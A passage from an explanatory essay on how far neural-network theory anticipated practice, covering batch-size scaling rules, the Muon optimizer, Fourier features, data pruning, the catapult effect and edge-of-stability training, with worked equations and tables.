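Theorists also take credit for the Muon optimizer, rules about batch size, a way of encoding the inputs of networks that represent images, and a method for choosing training data. The calculation came first for some of these, but engineers were already using others.

### Batch size as temperature

Engineers can shorten training by splitting a larger batch across more processors, but they then need a new learning rate. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, noted that in theory the learning rate should be multiplied by √k when the batch grows k-fold, to keep the variance of each update constant. In his experiments, multiplying by k worked better, and he wrote that he couldn't explain the discrepancy.

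Three years later, *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) tested the linear rule on a much larger scale. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 let them use 256 processors instead of 8, which cut training from 29 hours to one.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Rule | Test error |
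|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Baseline | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | No change | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Square root | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear | 23.74% |

The linear rule worked only with a warmup over the first five passes through the data. Without the warmup, the error was 24.84%. Error also rose with batches larger than 8,192, and training diverged above about 65,000.

Goyal and colleagues argued informally that if the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long has the same effect. Theorists extended the argument to the noise that comes from estimating the gradient on a small batch. Suppose that the true gradient is g and that one example's gradient differs from it by random noise with variance σ². A batch of B examples then has noise variance σ²/B, and one pass through N examples takes N/B steps. Over that pass, if g stays roughly constant, the weights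 move as follows:

- movement along the gradient: (N/B) · ηg = N(η/B)g
- variance of the random movement: (N/B) · η²σ²/B = N(η/B)²σ²

Both depend on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through η/B. Goyal's two successful runs have the same ratio, since 0.1/256 and 3.2/8,192 are both about 0.0004. The square-root rule keeps the noise of a single step constant but doesn't account for training taking fewer steps with a larger batch.

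If a particle rolls downhill while random collisions jostle it, the probability of finding it at a given position eventually becomes proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is its energy there and T is the temperature. If we treat the loss as the energy, SGD behaves like such a particle with a temperature proportional to η/B. A hotter particle escapes narrow valleys more easily and spends more time in broad ones. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski et al., 2017) and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) both derived the linear rule from this kind of model.

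Smith and Le also made the new prediction that an intermediate batch size should give the best test accuracy. They reasoned that noise helps by steering training towards broad valleys, but too much noise keeps the loss high. The best batch size should be proportional to the learning rate, the size of the training set and 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum, which sets how much of the previous update carries over into the next. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, should double the best batch size.

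Smith and Le tested this on handwritten digits with a network of 800 hidden units. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude and closely followed the momentum formula. It was proportional to the training set size only above about 20,000 images. They also found that penalizing large weights considerably shrank the accuracy gap between small and large batches, so noise isn't the only way to get the benefit of small batches.

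The same reasoning implies that an engineer can lower the temperature of training by enlarging the batch instead of lowering the learning rate. Smith, Kindermans and Le tested this on an image classifier in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017). At each point where the usual schedule divides the learning rate by five, they multiplied the batch size by five. The training curves were identical, and the larger batches needed far fewer updates.

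The temperature is only an analogy, because a literal temperature would require noise that is equally strong in every direction and doesn't change as the weights move. Smith and Le acknowledge that real gradient noise meets neither condition. The linear rule doesn't depend on either assumption. This case rates as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*, since Krizhevsky was using the rule before anyone could derive it.

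### The square root returns with Adam

If noise dominates the gradient, the typical size that Adam divides by is about σ/√B, so a larger batch makes that number smaller and the steps along the true gradient larger. The same two sums over one pass become:

- movement along the gradient: (N/B) · η√B · g/σ = N(η/√B)g/σ
- variance of the random movement: (N/B) · η² = N(η/√B)²

With Adam, the quantity to hold constant is η/√B, so the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version of this result in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. They also showed how to change Adam's other settings. Adam averages past gradients over roughly 1/(1 − β₁) steps and past squared gradients over roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps, and these averages should cover the same number of examples when the batch size changes.

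For a model tuned at batch size 256 with a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the full rule doubles the learning rate to 0.002 at batch size 1,024. The first average spans about 10 steps, or 2,560 examples, at the original batch size. At the new size, the same number of examples takes only 2.5 steps, so β₁ falls to 0.6. β₂ falls to 0.996 for the same reason. At batch size 8,192, the formula gives β₁ = −2.2, which is invalid. The full rule works for a 32-fold increase in batch size only if β₁ starts above about 0.97.

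In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, image classifiers on CIFAR-10 lost at most 3 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 256 to 8,192. In larger tests, the small-batch and large-batch models differed by at most 1.5 points of accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text. Experiments had already produced a square-root rule for LAMB, a relative of Adam, so the derivation again came after the rule, but the changes to β₁ and β₂ were new.

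The square-root rule did worse in later tests on language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports a search over Adam's settings on a model with 30 million parameters. From a batch size of 1 to 1,024, the rule calls for a 32-fold increase in the learning rate, but the best rate rose only about threefold. This may be partly because the rule is meant to reproduce a small-batch run, and the best large-batch run may not resemble it.

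The rule has a second weakness with very large batches, because averaging over so many examples removes most of the noise. Malladi and colleagues showed that their approximation can't exist when the noise is small compared with the gradient. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares more than 200 candidate rules, two of them from theory, for models trained with Muon and AdamW together. The researchers tuned a language model at 128,000 tokens per batch and then enlarged the batch. From 1 million tokens on, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving the settings alone, while a rule fitted to earlier experiments stayed closest to full retuning. The best rule for language models also didn't transfer well to an image classifier.

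Engineers still use the square-root rule for modest changes in batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses it as a heuristic for changes of up to a factor of four, while *EMA-Nesterov* (2026) reports better results for Muon with a fourth root, especially for large batches. As a general rule for training language models, the square root has *predicted wrongly*.

### Muon

Muon is an optimizer for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and its theoretical background is a simpler derivation of μP. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) measures weight matrices and their updates by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. It shows that every layer keeps learning at any width if the spectral norms of the weights and of each update are proportional to √(outputs/inputs). For a square hidden layer, these norms don't change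 with width, and under Adam the condition gives the same 1/n learning rate as the earlier derivation of μP.

Yang and colleagues also considered dividing each gradient matrix by its spectral norm. They used a separate learning rate for each layer instead, because calculating the norm takes a lot of compute.

Muon controls the norm directly. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V rotate or reflect vectors and Σ holds the singular values, which are the amounts of stretching along different directions. Muon keeps a running average of past gradients, takes its U and V, and replaces all the singular values with one:

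W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Suppose the gradient's singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1. Dividing the gradient by its spectral norm gives an update with singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the weights barely move in the weaker directions. Muon's update has a singular value of 1 in all three directions. To first order, the loss falls by the sum of the gradient's singular values, each multiplied by the matching singular value of the update. That is 10.1 for the rescaled gradient and 11.1 for Muon. No update with a spectral norm of 1 does better than UVᵀ by this measure.

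Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product. It scales the matrix to a standard size and applies the same polynomial five times, which changes each singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Starting values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7. The learning rate can absorb the difference between 0.7 and 1.

The spectral condition preceded Muon by about a year, and Muon's PyPI page lists Bernstein among the optimizer's authors. He and Laker Newhouse, another of those authors, had also proposed the polynomial iteration. So the theory wasn't fitted to the design afterwards, but the spectral condition specifies only how large an update should be, and the rescaled gradient satisfies it as well as Muon does. The condition did not predict that equalizing the singular values would make training faster.

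That evidence came from speed contests. According to PyPI, Muon cut the record time for training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 processor. It also improved the training speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 language model by a factor of 1.35.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, later adopted Muon to train larger models. *First instalment the Muon Optimizer tutorial series*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip. K2 came out in 2025, as did GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that was also trained with Muon. Most leading American developers don't publish their choice of optimizer, so it is hard to say how many of the strongest models of 2026 were trained with Muon.

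Engineers haven't adopted the theory's exact scaling. PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, includes Muon with three ways of scaling the update. Bernstein's version multiplies it by √(outputs/inputs), as the spectral condition requires. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that factor is 0.5. The default factor is similar but never goes below 1. Moonshot's version matches the typical entry size of AdamW's updates, so engineers can reuse learning rates they tuned for AdamW. But an orthogonal n × n matrix has entries of typical size 1/√n, so matching AdamW requires a factor that grows like √n. The spectral norm of the update then grows with width unless the engineer lowers the learning rate.

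The derivation also assumes that updates line up with the signals entering each layer. Yang and colleagues found this alignment in small networks with 300 units per layer, even with large batches. In Kosson and colleagues' language models, however, the updates soon lined up with those signals no better than the weights did.

Simon and colleagues count theoretically motivated optimizers among the practical gains from theory. That seems fair for Muon, and its grade is *changed practice*, though with less confidence than for μP. The theory supplied a way to measure updates and an efficient way to compute them, but experiments showed that this particular update was worth using.

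### Fourier features

The kernel limit has been useful for coordinate networks, which store a picture in their weights. A coordinate network is trained to take a pixel's position as input and return the colour there. Ordinary fully connected networks trained this way produce blurred pictures.

The NTK explains the blur, because a network in the kernel limit learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ. For a ReLU network with inputs on a circle, λ falls roughly as 1/k² for a pattern with k ripples. A pattern with 100 ripples therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to fit as one with a single ripple, and training usually ends before the fine detail appears.

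In 2020 Matthew Tancik and colleagues used this analysis to study a fix, which is to replace the coordinate x with waves before it enters the network:

γ(x) = (cos 2πbx, sin 2πbx)

The NTK of a fully connected network depends on two inputs of equal length only through their dot product. Here that product is

γ(x) · γ(x′) = cos 2πb(x − x′)

The kernel now depends only on the distance between the two positions, so the network treats every part of the image alike. The frequency b controls how quickly the similarity falls off with distance. If b is too low, the picture stays blurred, and if it is too high, the network fits the training pixels but fills the gaps between them with noise. Tancik's group drew many frequencies at random from a Gaussian distribution and found that the distribution's spread mattered much more than its shape.

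In their tests on photographs, these features cut the squared error to about a quarter of the error with raw coordinates. They also slightly outperformed the fixed set of frequencies used earlier that year in NeRF, a method for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. Several of the same researchers had developed NeRF and had included the waves because they improved the results.

The grade is *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. The theory turned a trick into a method with one adjustable number, though engineers still have to find its best value by trial and error. Since 2022, much of the work on 3D scenes has moved to faster methods that store learned features in a grid.

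### Choosing the training data

The perceptron calculation that gave an error of 1/α also shows why most training examples add little information. When the candidate students that still fit the data have an error of about ε, a random example rules out only about a fraction ε of them, because the others already agree with the teacher on it. New examples therefore become less informative as the error falls.

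Suppose that every example splits the remaining candidates in half. The number of candidates is proportional to (πε)^N, where ε is the error and N is the number of weights, so N such examples halve the error. With 1,000 weights, going from an error of 1% to 0.5% takes 100,000 additional random examples but 1,000 well-chosen ones. Error then falls exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law as it does with random examples.

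In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues did a full statistical-mechanics calculation for the related problem of discarding part of a large dataset. They ranked examples by their distance from the teacher's dividing plane. The theory predicted that it is best to keep the hard examples near the plane when data is plentiful and the easy ones far from it when data is scarce. The easy examples help when data is scarce because they point strongly along the teacher's weight vector and quickly reveal its general direction.

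The method reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data that must be collected. At an error of 1%, the student and teacher disagree on only about one random example in 100, so finding 1,000 useful examples means searching through about 100,000.

Sorscher's group then tested the prediction on real image classifiers, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With a good measure of difficulty, error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. The best measures needed labels and a lot of computation, so they also built a less demanding one that grouped similar images automatically and treated images far from the centre of their group as hard. It let them discard about 20% of ImageNet, roughly 250,000 photographs, without losing accuracy.

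Later results showed limits to the method. In 2023 Fadhel Ayed and Soufiane Hayou showed that methods that rank examples by a score often do worse than random selection when only a small share of the data is kept. The same year, Max Marion and colleagues pruned the text used to train language models and got better results with as little as 30% of the data, but the best documents to keep were of middling difficulty. The theory assumes that every label is correct, whereas some of the hardest text on the web is garbled.

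Researchers had shown before 2022 that image classifiers can do without many of their training examples, so the grade is *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. Developers of language models now filter their data heavily, but mostly by removing duplicates and using classifiers that score document quality. Neither method came from the perceptron calculation.

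## What happens when the learning rate exceeds the limit set by linear theory?

In linear theory, training diverges when the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at the initial weights. Engineers who tuned by trial and error often exceeded this limit without knowing it. By 2020 several groups had reported that a large initial learning rate tends to give better accuracy on new data than a small one. Many researchers attributed this to gradient noise.

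Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues solved a very simple network exactly in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). They found that, even without noise, a learning rate above 2/λ₀ can throw the weights out of a steep valley and into a flatter one, where the same learning rate is stable. They called this the catapult effect.

### A network with two numbers

The network has one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinear function. It trains on a single example, with input 1 and desired output 0:

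f = (1/√n) Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ, with loss L = ½f²

Many different settings of the weights give f = 0, and some of these minima are much flatter than others. The derivative of the loss with respect to uᵢ is fvᵢ/√n, and the derivative with respect to vᵢ is fuᵢ/√n. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

uᵢ ← uᵢ − (ηf/√n) vᵢ
vᵢ ← vᵢ − (ηf/√n) uᵢ

We don't need to follow the 2n weights, because the output f and one other number are enough:

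λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)

This is the sum of the squared derivatives of f, so it is the neural tangent kernel for the single training example. It equals the sharpness at any minimum and is close to it at the start of training.

To find the new output, we multiply the new uᵢ by the new vᵢ and add up over the units:

new Σuᵢvᵢ = Σuᵢvᵢ − (ηf/√n) Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) + (η²f²/n) Σuᵢvᵢ

Here Σuᵢvᵢ is √n·f and Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) is nλ. Dividing by √n gives

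fₜ₊₁ = fₜ (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)

For λ, we square the new weights and add them. The cross term −2(ηf/√n)uᵢvᵢ appears once in uᵢ² and once in vᵢ², which produces the 4 in

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

Both equations are exact.

### Three phases

If the width n is infinite, the 1/n terms vanish and the equations reduce to linear theory, in which λ never changes and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ₀. At finite width there are three cases.

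In the lazy phase, where ηλ₀ is below 2, the output f shrinks from the first step and stays small, so λ changes only by an amount of order 1/n.

If ηλ₀ is between 2 and 4, the output grows at first, as in linear theory. But ηλ − 4 is negative, so each step also lowers λ, by an amount that grows with f². Once f is comparable to √n, λ falls quickly, and when it drops below 2/η, the output can shrink to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. The output can't grow forever, because the second equation would then push λ below zero, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

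Above 4, ηλ − 4 is positive, so λ grows along with the output and training diverges.

We can follow a catapult with η = 1, n = 100, λ₀ = 3 and f₀ = 1:

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
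| 7 | −0.94 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The loss rises for four steps to more than 80 times its initial value and then collapses. At step 4, λ is still above 2, but the output shrinks because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.83. The kernel settles at about 0.18, well below the threshold of 2. In linear theory, the output would double in size at every step and the loss would pass 500,000 by step 10. If we start from λ₀ = 5 instead, λ reaches 38 after four steps and the loss diverges.

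### Why the infinite-width limit misses the catapult

A wider network takes longer to reach the turning point, because the output must first grow to about √n. In the example above, the output roughly doubles at each step, so making the network 100 times wider adds only three or four steps. The number of steps grows like log n, and Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the catapult happens within about the first 100 steps of training in practical networks.

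The usual infinite-width theorems fix the number of training steps and then let the width n grow. As n grows, the loss takes more steps to start falling, so these theorems describe only its initial rise. Lewkowycz and colleagues recover the catapult at infinite width by letting the number of steps grow in proportion to log n.

Finite-width corrections to the kernel limit don't accurately describe a catapult, however many terms we keep, because f²/n, where f is the network's output and n is its width, becomes about as large as the leading terms.

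Once the catapult is over, λ stops changing and the simple model behaves linearly again. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 512 images of handwritten digits. They replaced the network with its linear approximation after 10 steps. The approximation was as accurate as the full network for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, even though a linear approximation made at step 0 fails above 2/λ₀. This confirmation is fairly surprising, but it comes from one small network.

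### Tests on image classifiers

The derivation does not guarantee that the three phases exist in deep nonlinear networks. Lewkowycz and colleagues measured λ, now the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix, in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units and in a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer. They trained with squared error and without momentum.

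For the fully connected network, 2/λ₀ was 6.25. Below that learning rate, λ stayed constant. Above it, the loss jumped and recovered in under 10 steps, while λ fell below 2/η. The Wide ResNet had a threshold of 0.18 and behaved similarly, except that λ rose before it fell.

ReLU networks kept training at learning rates of up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted limit of 4/λ₀. For the fully connected network, that means 37.5 instead of 12.5. Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that the limit is always c/λ₀, where c depends mainly on the activation function. In their experiments, c was about 12 for ReLU networks and closer to the theoretical 4 for a tanh network. They do not know why ReLU networks tolerate higher learning rates, but suggest that these networks may have an additional way of reducing their curvature.

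Later theory found that quadratic models, which keep the first- and second-order terms of the Taylor expansion, have the same learning-rate limit as the simple network. *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as 4/λ₀, twice the critical learning rate, compared with about six times the critical rate for ReLU networks. The matching limits are not an independent check, because the simple network's output is a sum of products of two weights and so is already quadratic.

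In *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2022) tested the upper limit separately by searching for the largest learning rate at which each network could match a linear classifier's accuracy within 10 passes through the data. They used fully connected ReLU networks with 5 to 30 layers and 25 random initializations for each design. The largest workable rate was always above 2/λ₀, so the linear limit was again too low.

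But the largest workable learning rate was not inversely proportional to the sharpness λ₀, as a limit of 12/λ₀ would imply. In networks with the scaling that the kernel limit uses, 2/λ₀ rose steadily with depth, while the largest workable rate first rose and then fell.

Iyer and colleagues found a simpler pattern with the usual initialization for ReLU networks. When the width was large enough relative to the depth, the largest workable learning rate fell roughly as (depth × width)^(−0.7), so a 16-fold increase in depth times width lowers it about 7-fold. They have no theory for the exponent, and it changed with the data.

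Their test differs from the one in 2020. A network can pass it and still become unstable later, and they trained the first layer at a hundredth of the learning rate used elsewhere. Still, c seems to depend on more than the activation function, so 12/λ₀ is a rough guide at best.

### Is the best accuracy in the catapult phase?

Researchers had noticed by 2016 that networks at flatter minima are often more accurate on new data. Because the catapult leads to flatter minima, Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that the best learning rate usually lies between 2/λ₀ and the upper limit.

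A fair comparison is difficult because a network with a tiny learning rate has barely moved from its starting point after 12,000 steps. The researchers therefore compared networks both after the same number of steps and after the same value of the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps, which they call physical time. In the second comparison, a run with a tenth of the learning rate gets ten times as many steps.

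With equal steps, the best accuracy was in the catapult phase in every case, close to the upper limit. With equal physical time, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 still did best above 2/λ₀, provided that all runs finished with the same small learning rate. A smaller convolutional network was about equally accurate at every learning rate up to the limit, and its accuracy did not correlate with λ. A large learning rate never did worse in these comparisons, but part of its advantage comes from moving the weights further per step. Most settings were also tested with only one set of random initial weights.

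Zhu and colleagues looked for a different reason catapults might help. They measured how closely a trained network's sensitivity to each input direction matched that of the true function, or of a very accurate model when the true function was unknown. The match improved with the number of catapults. On an artificial dataset, cutting the batch size from 2,000 to 5 raised the match from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches also caused more catapults, but they change training in other ways too, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the catapults caused the improvement.

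They found stronger evidence that the mechanism itself occurs in realistic networks. They split the loss along the eigenvectors of the NTK matrix, and the spike appeared only in the few directions with the largest eigenvalues, while the rest of the loss kept falling. This explains why the loss can return quickly to its level before the spike. They also raised the learning rate in stages, triggering a new catapult each time. Because every catapult lowered λ, the network could eventually train at a learning rate that would have made it diverge at the start.

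### Spikes when training on one example at a time

*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) extends the simple model to training on one randomly chosen example per step. The examples differ in input size s, and all have a desired output of 0. While f is small compared with √n, each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλs².

Suppose ηλ = 3 and there are two equally common examples, with s² = 1 and s² = 0.1. A step on the first doubles the size of the output, and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.7. One step on each multiplies the size by 1.4, so the output grows over time and a large spike is almost certain. If we trained on both examples together, the average s² would be 0.55, so each step would multiply the output by −0.65 and the loss would fall smoothly. Training on single examples can therefore cause a catapult at a learning rate that is stable for full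 batches.

If the second example instead has s² = 0.4, it multiplies the output by −0.2, and one step on each example shrinks the output to 40% of its size. The output usually decays, but a long run of steps on the first example can still produce a spike. Gess and Heydecker prove that the probability of such a spike falls only as a power of the width n, not exponentially as one might expect. It falls roughly as n^(−0.39) in my example, and in one of theirs it is still about 25% when n is a trillion. They also prove that the curvature almost never falls substantially without a spike.

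These theorems fit the common observation that training with small batches produces many spikes, whereas the original model produces just one. They cover a network with one-dimensional inputs, and for ReLU units they also require a special initialization.

### Classification losses

The original analysis used squared error, but most classifiers and all standard language models train with cross-entropy. This loss converts the network's output scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. Its curvature changes as the scores change, so λ₀ alone no longer determines the threshold.

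Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, studied logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. They proved that a catapult phase exists for a linear network with one hidden layer when the data consist of two identical inputs with opposite labels. In small experiments, it also appeared on other datasets whose classes no straight line can separate. It doesn't appear when a line can separate the classes, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum at finite weights.

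Huang and colleagues also trained linear networks to tell cars from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. With equal steps, the catapult phase gave the best accuracy. With equal physical time, the catapult phase did worse than the lazy phase, and it came out ahead only when they finished training with a small learning rate, as engineers usually do.

The catapult probably doesn't explain why large language models tolerate high learning rates. Under the standard scaling of initial weights with a single learning rate, infinite-width theory requires the rate to fall as 1/n, where n is the width. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best rate often falls only as about 1/√n. At that scaling, a model 16 times wider needs a rate about 4 times lower, rather than the 16 times lower that the theory requires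 and that Lingle's transformers showed.

Haas and colleagues solved the two-layer linear network again with the standard scaling and found that its catapult phase also shrinks as 1/n, so a catapult can't keep training stable at a rate of 1/√n. They attribute the stability at that rate to cross-entropy instead. With squared error, an output score that is far too large produces an equally large gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is the difference between a predicted probability and 0 or 1, so it always stays between -1 and 1. The scores can grow very large while the hidden layers keep training normally. Haas and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks and confirmed it in experiments with image and language models.

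### What was new, and who uses it

Engineers already knew that large learning rates worked, and researchers suspected that they led to flatter minima. The catapult model added a threshold for the change in behaviour, a short spike in the loss, a fall in λ to below 2/η and a return to linear training. Lewkowycz and colleagues published the theory together with its tests, so readers can't verify whether the theory came before the results. But the threshold of 2/λ₀ has no fitted constant, and Zhu and colleagues later reproduced the loss spike and the fall in λ with other networks and datasets.

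The case therefore rates as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. Linear theory *predicted wrongly* that networks of ordinary width would diverge at learning rates above 2/λ₀. The upper limit of 4/λ₀ was also *predicted wrongly* for ReLU networks, and experiments supplied the replacement, 12/λ₀.

The formula has had little visible effect on how engineers choose learning rates. Haas and colleagues describe the dominant practice as tuning one learning rate at each model size, and Iyer and colleagues conclude that the rate still has to be tuned for each problem. Measuring λ₀ would give an engineer only a rough upper limit, and only for squared error and plain gradient descent. Momentum moves the threshold, and in ReLU networks trained with momentum, λ does not stay constant even at low learning rates. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*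 (2023) reports that, with the same warmup, sharpness drops much more steeply with momentum than with plain gradient descent.

Warmup also makes the limit at the initial weights less relevant. Justin Gilmer and others argued in a 2022 study, cited by Iyer and colleagues, that warmup stabilizes training by reducing the sharpness before the learning rate reaches its peak. The staged increases in Zhu and colleagues' experiments worked in a similar way. Engineers adopted warmup years before the catapult model, so the theory at most helps explain an existing practice. The model also covers only the first steps of training, and in many networks the sharpness later climbs back to about 2/η and stays there.

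## Did theory foresee training at the edge of stability?

The catapult happens when the learning rate η is too large for the initial weights. In most training runs the sharpness starts below 2/η, so linear theory gives no reason to expect instability. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four coauthors reported that the sharpness usually rises to 2/η, and that training then continues there without diverging.

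### Experiments without gradient noise

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* uses the whole training set to compute every gradient. Engineers almost never train this way, but it removes the randomness of small batches and isolates the effect of the learning rate.

In one experiment, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 2/600, the threshold was 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but the network reached 99% accuracy before the sharpness reached 600. The researchers named this rise progressive sharpening.

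With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then oscillated along the direction of greatest curvature with growing swings, as they would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but it did not keep growing as it would have on a quadratic loss. The sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above, and the loss jumped up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability.

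Another run showed that the threshold was holding the sharpness down. The researchers trained with a threshold of 200 for 6,000 steps, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold rose to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at 300.

They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because this loss has little curvature once the network is confident in its answers.

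Avoiding the threshold would make training much slower for one of the standard classifiers. When it was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness from ever reaching the threshold, the learning rate would have to stay below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

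### What theorists had expected

Many proofs that gradient descent works rely on a result called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηℓ/2) |∇L|²

This is positive only if ℓ is below 2/η. That condition fails at the edge of stability, so these proofs don't apply to the runs in Cohen's experiments.

The lemma also suggests a learning rate of η = 1/ℓ, which makes the guaranteed decrease largest. The researchers tried resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step. The loss then fell steadily, but training was much slower than with a fixed learning rate of 1/(initial sharpness), even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

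The kernel limit contradicts the experiments more directly. In an infinitely wide lazy network, the Hessian hardly changes during training, so the sharpness can't rise much. The experiments showed less sharpening in wider networks, which fits the theory, but the sharpness of the image classifier above rose about 350-fold.

Lewkowycz and colleagues' two-number model also fails to show the effect, because its curvature never rises while ηλ is below 4. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a product of four adjustable numbers, with the loss ½(1 − xyzw)². They proved that, for small enough learning rates, gradient descent from a wide range of starting points ends with a sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. Models that multiply only two layers often end with a sharpness far below 2/η. Depth therefore seems to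 matter, although the four-number model is much simpler than a neural network.

Earlier experiments had shown signs of the edge of stability. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues published a table in which the final sharpness of networks trained on full batches was close to 2/η. Stability explains why the final sharpness can't exceed 2/η, but not why it should be so close. In 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues conjectured that the sharpness grows until training is about to become unstable, which for full batches happens at 2/η. This nearly predicted the edge of stability, but they had generalized from small-batch measurements and ran no full-batch experiments.

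### Why training doesn't diverge

On a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, so a growing oscillation keeps growing. On a real loss the curvature varies, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that a large oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

Suppose the weights sit at a distance x from a central point w, along the direction u of greatest curvature. If S is the sharpness at w, the gradient is approximately

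∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu produces the swing and changes sign whenever the weights cross to the other side. The term ½x²∇S points towards higher sharpness on both sides because x is squared. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness at every step, and more strongly when the swing is wide.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two equations then describe the process:

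xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ
yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

Here α = −∇L · ∇S measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = |∇S|² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The minus sign in the equation for x means the weights change sides at every step.

We can follow one cycle with η = 0.1 (so the threshold is 20), α = 4, β = 8 and a starting swing of x = 0.5. The swing also adds about x²/η to the loss.

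| Step | Sharpness | Size of swing | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 0.59 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 21.9 | 1.05 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 20.4 | 1.93 | 37.2 |
| 16 | 16.6 | 1.07 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 19.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The sharpness starts at the threshold and rises, so the swing begins to grow. Once the swing is wider than √(2α/β), which is 1 here, it lowers the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it. The sharpness falls below 20 at step 13. The swing then shrinks until it has almost no effect, and ordinary descent pushes the sharpness back up to 20 at about step 27. With a change of variables, the equations for the swing and the sharpness are the ones ecologists use for predator and prey populations, with the swing as the predators.

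If the swing is exactly 1 and the sharpness exactly 20, both stay constant. In experiments with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, Damian and colleagues found that training settled near this resting point after a few cycles. A version of the equations whose coefficients change during training closely matched the loss and sharpness.

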